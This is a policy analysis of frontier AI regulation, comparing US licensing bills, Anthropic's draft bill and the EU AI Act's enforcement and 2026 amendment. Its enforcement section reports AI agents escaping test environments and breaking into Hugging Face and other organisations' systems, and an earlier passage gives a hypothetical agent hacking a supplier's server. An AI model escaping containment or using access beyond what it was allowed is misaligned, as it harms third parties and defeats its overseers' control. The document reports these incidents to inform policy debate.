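In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and influential case for government oversight. They identified three problems. A model can develop dangerous capabilities that even its developer did not expect. Safeguards on a released model can fail. A model can also spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation, and by then it is too late to regulate it.

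The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and a way to make developers comply. It described voluntary commitments as a useful start but not enough. It considered two stronger options, a supervisory authority with enforcement powers and licences for deploying or even developing frontier models, and noted that governments already license air travel, drug manufacturing and other risky activities. Since then, the Fable 5 dispute has centred on the second problem the paper identified. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would put prior approval into US law.

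Licensing can benefit the companies it restrains. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, a study of medical devices in the United States and Europe, fitted a model to market data and concluded that without the information from required tests, buyers' fear of bad products would shut the market down. Developers have found many buyers for AI models without a licensing system, so this argument doesn't apply directly to AI. It may apply to hospitals, banks and governments, which have more to lose from an AI model they can't assess.

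Critics replied in 2023 that licensing would protect established companies. A large company can pay lawyers through a long review that could bankrupt a start-up. The critics had reason to be suspicious, since Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency that May.

Evidence from medical devices supports the concern. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) found that when the FDA eased its rules for certain established devices, new companies entered, prices fell and innovation increased, most of all among smaller firms and those with less regulatory experience. Stern also found that small, privately owned companies made up a lower share of pioneers than of followers, although the samples were small and the difference was only weakly significant.

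Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that regulation could reduce competition, and wanted it to cover only the most capable models. A high threshold would exempt most start-ups, and the cost of computing power already keeps nearly all of them from training such models. This argument is persuasive about small companies that build apps on somebody else's model, but less so about well-funded newcomers nearing the threshold, which are the biggest competitive threat to incumbents.

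Rogers studied devices whose risks the FDA already understood, so the results are weak evidence about removing review from a new and possibly dangerous technology. But they suggest that a regulator should relax its requirements as it learns more about a technology's risks. A regulator can also reduce the burden on newcomers directly. For example, the FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first drug application. Published criteria probably help newcomers most, because an experienced company already knows what reviewers want.

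How much licensing favours incumbents also depends on the alternative. A licensing law with published criteria, a 45-day deadline and a right of appeal would be fairer to start-ups than the informal US system of summer 2026, but worse for them than California's disclosure rules. Licensing is therefore easiest to justify for the few models that could do serious damage before anyone could withdraw them.

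## Three bills in Congress to regulate frontier AI

Three bills in Congress would give the federal government explicit power to stop a frontier model: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

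In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found that the three bills share a structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Commerce also sent Anthropic the June letter, but under a statute a developer could at least read the rules beforehand.

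| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Revised on 19 November | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Discussion draft of 2 December |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Safety standard | No binding federal standards | Approval for each release | Standards set by the government |
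| Can a developer release without approval? | Yes, unless the government blocks the model | No | Only after government tests, and the Commerce Secretary can block the release |

### FRONTIER: private verifiers and no binding standards

An independent verification organization is a government-approved private body that audits or tests AI developers. The first version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which she led with Representative Jay Obernolte in July, shows how such a system could work. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists that version as pending in committee. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision, but she says they are still talking.

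Under the July bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Each very large developer would need a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a verifier would assess whether the framework would be adequate if followed. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this to writing detailed technical standards into law, because verifiers can change their methods as models change.

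PRIA, a service that summarises legislation, gives the bill's thresholds as $50 million for developers in general and $5 billion in revenue for very large ones. According to BillTrack50, the very large category also depends on development spending. If a company had to exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds, a laboratory that spent billions on training but had nothing to sell yet would avoid outside assessment. In a release, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends the link to research spending as a way to spare smaller companies. A test based on spending alone would also spare them, while still covering the laboratory.

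According to Fathom, an organisation that supports it, the bill holds developers and verifiers to one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". That standard states an aim and leaves the verifier to judge what is adequate, so a developer could not learn from the statute what score its model must achieve on any test. In their September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories asked instead for mandatory standards set by the government, a demand the revised FRONTIER Act does not meet.

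Competition between verifiers could make the problem worse. If one verifier wanted six weeks of tests and another wanted two, a developer in a hurry would hire the second. Fathom responds that the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". This would work well for frequent failures, such as safeguards that users break every week, but less well for catastrophes, because a lenient verifier might go years without a visible mistake. The regulator could find lenient verifiers sooner by repeating a sample of their assessments.

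The Under Secretary would also have to write many rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several, including minimum requirements for the frameworks, licensing procedures for verifiers, conflict-of-interest rules and a definition of "substantial modification". The July bill created this official in a single line of its definitions section. Until the rules existed, a developer would know that it needed an assessment but not what it would involve. There might also be too few verifiers at first, and the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to monitor their capacity.

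The main control over a particular model would be an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to PRIA, a company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million, and individuals could go to prison for up to ten years. For ordinary violations, the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could therefore cost $30 million, enough to matter to a company that could treat California's $1 million maximum as a minor expense.

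### MONITOR: approval before release

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act as part of a larger AI safety package, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Of the three bills, it is the only one Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. A verification organization would evaluate an advanced model, and the developer could not release it without approval.

Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. It would still be a large legal change, because the June order does not forbid a launch that officials oppose.

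Splitting the work between a private tester and a public authority creates a new uncertainty, because a model might pass its evaluation and still be denied approval. Officials might, for example, know about a new kind of attack from classified information. Developers could plan much better if the law specified how much weight officials must give the evaluation and required them to explain in writing any decision that departs from it.

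Hashim and colleagues mention no deadline for the evaluation or the approval. If there were none, a developer's main protection against delay would be the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies and order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably. But courts seldom treat a few months as unreasonable, and the lawsuit could easily outlast the model's lead over its competitors. A fixed review timeline, like those the FDA and CFIUS follow, would be far more useful.

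How updates are treated also matters more under MONITOR. The July version of FRONTIER requires a developer to publish another report after a substantial modification, which it can do on the day of the update. If a substantial modification needed new approval, and each approval took 45 days, a developer with monthly updates would finish its second update before it could release the first. The regulator would have to exempt minor changes or approve a range of changes in advance.

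### SAFE: government tests, limits on growth and liability

The SAFE AI Act is the only bipartisan proposal of the three, though Maloy is so far its one Republican sponsor. She and her co-sponsors published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Of the three bills, it would do the most to give the government its own technical knowledge, because government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally.

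Internal use matters because a model can do damage before its public release. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs points to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. A law that applied only at public release would come too late for these cases. The drawback is that a company's own researchers, who increasingly rely on its models for their work, could not use a new one until the evaluators had tested it.

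Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could also block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would know from published standards what to build and test, but they would lose much of this benefit if the Secretary could freely block a model that met the standards. The law could limit this risk by presuming that such a model is safe enough unless new evidence appears, much as CFIUS does not normally reopen a deal it has cleared.

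SAFE is also the first of these bills to address the pace of AI development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without human direction.

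A limit on inputs would be fairly easy to plan for, because a company could work out its earliest release dates before it bought any chips. Suppose a company could at most triple its training compute each year, and its model of October 2027 used 10^26 operations. It could release a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations in October 2028. It would have to wait until about March 2029 to release one trained with 5 × 10^26, since compute that triples each year takes 1.47 years to grow fivefold (3^1.47 ≈ 5).

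A limit on capabilities would be harder to plan for, because a developer finds out how capable a model is only after paying for most of the training. But it would be closer to what the government cares about. By the slowest estimate in *The Closing Window*, the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A company that tripled its compute over a year could then train a model as capable as one trained with nine times the original compute and last year's methods. The regulator would need to count both the added compute and the better methods, or companies could comply with the limit while their models improved much faster than the regulator intended.

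SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For example, a company might ask an AI agent to test the security of the company's website, and the agent might break into a supplier's server to finish the job. The supplier could then seek compensation from the developer. Liability would give developers a strong financial reason to prevent such accidents even where no standard covered them. But developers would find it difficult to budget for, because the cost would depend on what customers ask the model to do and what courts count as unintended. If the customer had told the agent to use "any means necessary", the developer would probably argue that the customer intended the break-in.

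Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. At the rates in *The Closing Window*, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 5 to about 460 in that time. But the regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and developers need time to read them.

The Secretary's emergency power would start almost immediately. Jacobs describes it as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and the sponsors promise due process. But for up to 18 months, developers could face an emergency order before the government had published the standards that would help them foresee one. The sponsors could shorten this gap by requiring provisional guidance within, say, 90 days.

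### From a finished model to a lawful release

Suppose each bill became law on 1 March 2027 and a very large developer finished a model on 1 October 2028. SAFE's 18 months would have ended on 1 September. This example assumes that the other two laws were also fully in force and that the release rules in the July version of FRONTIER applied. In the table, "open" marks a step for which Hashim and colleagues report no time limit.

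| Bill | Step before release | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | The developer publishes a report on the model's capabilities, uses, restrictions and risks | Before or at release |
| MONITOR | A verification organization evaluates the model | Open |
| MONITOR | The developer obtains approval | Open |
| SAFE | Government evaluators test the model, before any internal deployment | Open |
| SAFE | The developer corrects any failure to meet the standards, and the evaluators test again | Open |
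| SAFE | The Commerce Secretary considers whether to block the release | Open |

Under FRONTIER, the earliest lawful release date is 1 October 2028, if the developer's report is ready. The verifier assesses the developer's framework periodically, so the developer does not have to wait for a new assessment before launch. The government could stop the model only with an emergency order.

Under MONITOR, the developer could not promise customers a release date. If the evaluation took four weeks and the approval another 45 days, the model could go on sale on 13 December 2028. If the approval took ten months, the FDA's goal for reviewing a standard drug, customers would wait until 29 August 2029. The developer would probably have a better model by then and might never release this one.

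The release date under SAFE is also not fixed, but the evaluators could save time by testing earlier versions during training. If they needed only one more week and the Secretary did not object, the developer could release the model on 8 October. SAFE, the bill with the strongest controls, could therefore cause a shorter delay than MONITOR. A failed test would change this, because retraining might take months and the evaluators would then have to start again.

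A model finished a year earlier, on 1 October 2027, would avoid SAFE's main requirements, and the developer could release it the same day unless the Secretary issued an emergency order. Companies would therefore have a reason to finish large models before the September 2028 deadline. Congress could discourage a rush by applying the standards, after a further transition period, to models already on the market.

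Of the three bills, FRONTIER makes launch dates the most predictable but gives the government the least control over an ordinary launch, while MONITOR does the reverse. SAFE could do reasonably well on both if the government published its standards early and set a deadline for the tests. In the investment example at the start, a firm gained more from criteria clear enough to predict the decision than from a faster decision. That is a reason to prefer SAFE's published standards to a licence with a deadline but vague criteria. However, SAFE's liability rules and growth limits would still expose developers to large costs they could not calculate in advance.

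### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has circulated a fourth proposal to members of Congress, a confidential draft that Politico published on 16 October. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it reflected policies the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. California uses similar numbers to define what developers must plan for and report, but here they would limit what the government could stop. The standard also does not specify how likely the harm must be. A judge could read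 it as covering a 2% chance of a $100 billion disaster, or as requiring the government to show that the disaster would probably happen.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. If it found the risk in the first week of a two-month assessment, it would not have to report it until the assessment was over.

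To get a blocking order, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public.

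Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The government must already have shown a grave risk, so the draft is a little less one-sided than this suggests. But a judge could accept that the risk was real and still refuse the order because too many businesses depended on the model. The draft would be fairer if it told the court to weigh both harms.

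Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make a court order restricting a frontier model harder to get than it is under existing law. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This criticism is strong with respect to the states. At the federal level, much depends on whether the department could still send export-control letters like the one in June. If it could, it could avoid the new procedure, and if not, it would lose its fastest power.

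Hashim also criticises the draft's treatment of evaluators and its lack of room for change. Evaluators could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. These rules would be very predictable for developers, but only Congress could tighten them, and Anthropic itself expects AI to advance quickly. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and with addressing containment failures and automated AI research, where it improves on the July version of FRONTIER.

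The draft would have helped Anthropic a great deal in June. The department would have had to prove to a judge that Amazon's jailbreak created a risk on this scale, and Anthropic could have answered with its tests showing that weaker models found the same flaws. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company protecting itself after an arbitrary order. That motive is plausible, but a court hearing would also protect Anthropic's competitors and their customers. The draft's more serious weakness is that a hearing takes time, and a cyberattack can spread in hours. Congress could let the department suspend a model immediately for a few days while a judge considered the case, and require evidence to continue the suspension.

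After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

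## The EU AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The European Union already has a regulator for frontier AI, while Congress is still debating whether to create one. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, which are the products that companies build with models, such as software that ranks job applicants. An amendment in July 2026 postponed many duties for high-risk systems but left the duties for models on schedule.

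### How the Act reaches foreign developers

The Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including over the internet, wherever the developer has its headquarters. The Commission therefore does not have to decide whether a customer who only sends prompts has received the model, the question that weakened the US export-control order. The Act also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. A company in São Paulo that uses an AI system to screen job applicants for an employer in Lisbon would have to comply.

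A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a model there. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives European officials someone within the jurisdiction of their own courts, although most of the evidence stays abroad.

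A laboratory with no European customers has no duties under the Act's rules for AI models, even if its model could be used to attack a European hospital. The Commission can order a model off the European market but cannot make a foreign company keep supplying one, so the Act would not have restored access to Fable 5 in June. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act addresses Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers.

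### From training run to incident report

The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Its developer must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
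- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data, using the Commission's template.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations.

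A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. If it decides on 1 March to train a model using 3 × 10^25 operations, it must notify by 15 March, probably months before the model exists. With the notification, it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the model keeps its classification. If the Commission classified a model by its own decision, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

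The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. The risks listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) are cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation of people, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The developer must also protect the model from theft, secure the buildings that house it, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

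No official has to approve the model before release. A developer that has done this work can launch on the day it chooses, as it can in California, while the Commission has powers over the model that California lacks:

| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | To check compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
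| Require risk reduction (Article 93) | When an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | For deliberate or negligent breaches, including refusing access or giving misleading information |

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million. That is far more than the $1 million California can sue for.

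The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its amount. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. In March the Commission published draft rules of procedure for these cases. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) describes them as combining broad access powers with "tightly structured defence rights".

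The Act is less predictable about recalls, the Commission's most drastic power. It specifies what an evaluation must find before the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, but requires only that a recall be "necessary and appropriate". The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a developer could spend a year or more not knowing whether it may keep selling its model. The Commission could fix both problems without new legislation by publishing guidelines on when it would consider a recall and how long each stage should normally take.

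### The Code of Practice

The duties above are broad. "Without undue delay" could mean a day or a month, and the Act doesn't specify how many tests are enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of this detail. Signing is voluntary. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

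A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework that states in advance which levels of risk it will accept. For each new model, it identifies risks, runs evaluations, compares the results with those levels and adds safeguards if necessary. It normally sends the AI Office a report on this work by the time it releases the model. The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines for a first report after an incident. Signatories have two days if a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

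Signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI mainly helps a company predict what the AI Office will require of it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, officials focus on whether a signatory is keeping its commitments, and they may take those commitments into account when setting a fine. Signing does not prove compliance, because the Act presumes compliance only for companies that follow official European standards, and none yet exist for general-purpose models.

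A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act and show that its own methods are adequate. The guidelines suggest that it compare those methods with the Code point by point and explain the gaps. They also warn that it may receive more requests for information and access, since officials will know less about how the company works. Suppose a developer's policy allows 20 days to report a cybersecurity breach. A signatory would know from the Code that this is too slow, but a non-signatory would have to persuade the AI Office that it is not undue delay.

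Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright provisions as overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and went far beyond the Act.

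Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty is hard to accept for the incident deadlines, which are more exact than anything in the statute. The complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act is stronger. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU, found that the AI Office now expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The law requires companies to comply with the Act, not the Code. If officials treat every measure in the Code as the minimum, a voluntary document will have become binding without a vote by any legislature. Meta could test this in court if the Commission fined it solely for departing from the Code.

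### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of these companies had not published the summary of their training data, which had been required for more than a year. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for failing to answer.

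The Commission soon faced a harder case when American laboratories reported incidents involving their models. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

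Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the blog post came first. The order matters because an incident report is of little use to a regulator that already knows about the incident.

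On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic (dpa-AFX (2026), in *KI-Angriffe*). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

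Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. After four months, the Commission had therefore used only its mildest power, the request for information.

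It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption covers the tests. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act defines that as a planned trial outside the laboratory, so an escape does not count. However, the Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

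The Commission's argument is strongest if the agent ran on a model that the company already sold in Europe, because the full duties would have applied to that model. It is weaker if the model was unreleased. The timing of the break-ins could also weaken the argument, because the power to fine began only in August. A company could argue that it can't be fined for a failure in July, and the Commission would probably answer that a poor risk assessment remains a breach until the company corrects it. Until a court decides these points or the EU amends the text, developers can't be sure how carefully the Act requires them to contain an experiment.

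The AI Office also has few people for this work. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. A team of 38 can check some of the declarations from the few companies with the most capable models, but not those of every developer that has to make them.

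Political pressure could also limit enforcement. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. The Commission has the legal authority to fine OpenAI or Anthropic, but it must consider how the US government would respond.

### Whether EU rules spread abroad

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" to describe how EU rules spread abroad through access to the EU market. Companies may apply EU rules worldwide because that is cheaper than making a separate version for Europe. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own companies already follow them.

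The first of these is plausible for frontier models, up to a point. A developer trains a model once and can use the same risk assessment and test results everywhere, so a duty to test is likely to benefit customers outside Europe. Five of the six full signatories named above are American. But many of them published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so not all of their testing is due to the EU. Duties about the service, such as labelling AI-generated images, are easier to confine to European users.

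A developer can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next image-processing Llama models in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its dispute with regulators was mostly about data protection, and Meta had an interest in blaming them. Still, the company gave up European users to avoid European rules rather than adopt those rules worldwide.

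There is little evidence that governments have copied the EU's rules for frontier models. California requires a published framework and incident reports, as the Code does, but its threshold is ten times higher and it created no power to recall a model. New York then copied California. The Commission is seeking a global pact rather than relying on market access to spread its rules. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Brussels renewed its push for the pact in November, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

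### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, amended the Act with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main change concerns high-risk systems, whose developers must manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight and meet requirements for accuracy. Cooley, a law firm, sets out the old and new dates:

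| Duty or power | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
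| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

A developer such as OpenAI therefore got no extra time for its models, though it might benefit if it also sells a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool. A hospital software company that builds on OpenAI's model got another year for a product that counts as a medical device, but OpenAI must already give the company the information it needs about the model.

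The amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider developed the underlying model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Office can inspect these companies on site and recover its costs when it establishes a breach. A company that sells a chatbot based on its own model will mostly deal with one supervisor instead of up to 27 national ones, which makes the rules more predictable. National authorities lose some control but keep it in sensitive areas such as law enforcement and border management.

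### Missing standards and fixed dates

The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. For example, it requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but does not give a figure for a program that ranks job applicants. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard can presume they meet the requirements it covers.

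In 2023 the Commission asked for these standards by April 2025, but they were not ready in time. Many governments were also late. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these delays had made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

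The European Commission's original proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (19 November 2025), would have tied the start of the duties to a Commission decision that adequate standards or other guidance were available. After that decision, companies would have had six months to comply for systems used in areas such as hiring, and twelve months for AI inside regulated products. Without a decision, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

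Lawmakers stopped tying the start date to the Commission's finding that standards were ready, and kept the proposal's final dates. If the Commission had found the standards ready on 1 March 2027, the hiring rules would have started on 1 September 2027 under the proposal, but the adopted text starts them three months later. Companies can now put a fixed date in their contracts instead of guessing when the Commission will act, but job applicants lost the chance of earlier protection.

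Companies may still lack standards to work with when the fixed dates arrive. This could also have happened under the proposal, whose final dates would have applied whether or not the standards were ready. The amendment requires the Commission to request unified standards covering both the AI Act and existing product law. This should eventually save manufacturers from following two sets, but it could also give the standards bodies more to finish before 2028.

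### Relief for the unready or a penalty for the prepared?

The case for the delay is that it spared companies duties they could not yet reliably meet. Without it, a developer of recruitment software could have built its own system for measuring accuracy, at the risk of a fine if it guessed wrong, and later found that the official standard used a different method. Some companies would also have struggled to find an authority able to answer their questions.

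The case against the postponement is that companies which took the law seriously paid for work that their competitors could put off. Suppose compliance costs €300,000. At a 10% discount rate, doing the work 16 months later saves a competitor about €36,000 in today's money (300,000 − 300,000 / 1.1^(16/12)). If the standards then force the prepared company to redo a third of its work, it spends another €100,000. Most of its loss therefore comes from acting before the standards existed, and it would have spent that €100,000 even without a postponement.

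There is little direct evidence of what companies lost. Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, advised them to keep "binary readiness plans" for both the August 2026 and December 2027 dates (Agent Liability EU). Preparing for both dates would have cost more than preparing for one, but the advice is not evidence of how many companies did so. Some of the early work, such as records of training data and a process for human oversight, will also be useful under almost any standard, and a cautious customer may prefer a supplier that already has them.

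The lateness of the postponement did more damage than the postponement itself. A company that needed six months to comply had to start by early February, when the postponement was only a proposal. Mondaq reported that lawmakers had expected to agree in late April, but a dispute over regulated products delayed them. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. By then, companies that had started on time had spent most of their compliance budgets, and those that had bet on a postponement were right. More companies will make that bet the next time a deadline approaches without finished standards.

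The rule for systems already on sale gives companies another reason to delay. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date has to meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid requirements that would apply immediately to a rival launched a month later. Job applicants may go without the protection of those requirements for as long as employers keep using the old software, even after the 16-month postponement ends.

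On balance, the missing standards justified a postponement, but lawmakers should have adopted it much sooner. They could avoid another late postponement by setting a date, say 2 June 2027, after which they would not move the December deadline again. Before that date, the Commission would have to report which standards were ready and publish interim guidance for the rest. Companies would then have six months to act on that information, and those that had already prepared would know that their competitors had to catch up.

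## Europe's proposed sovereignty rules for cloud and AI services

The AI Act cannot keep a foreign model running in Europe if another government cuts off access to it. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), COM(2026) 502, would reduce that risk by setting sovereignty standards for the cloud services that public bodies buy. These services provide computing power, storage or software over a network. Three non-European companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

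The Commission published the proposal on 3 June 2026, nine days before the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* treats the suspension as demonstrating in practice the dependency European policymakers had described.

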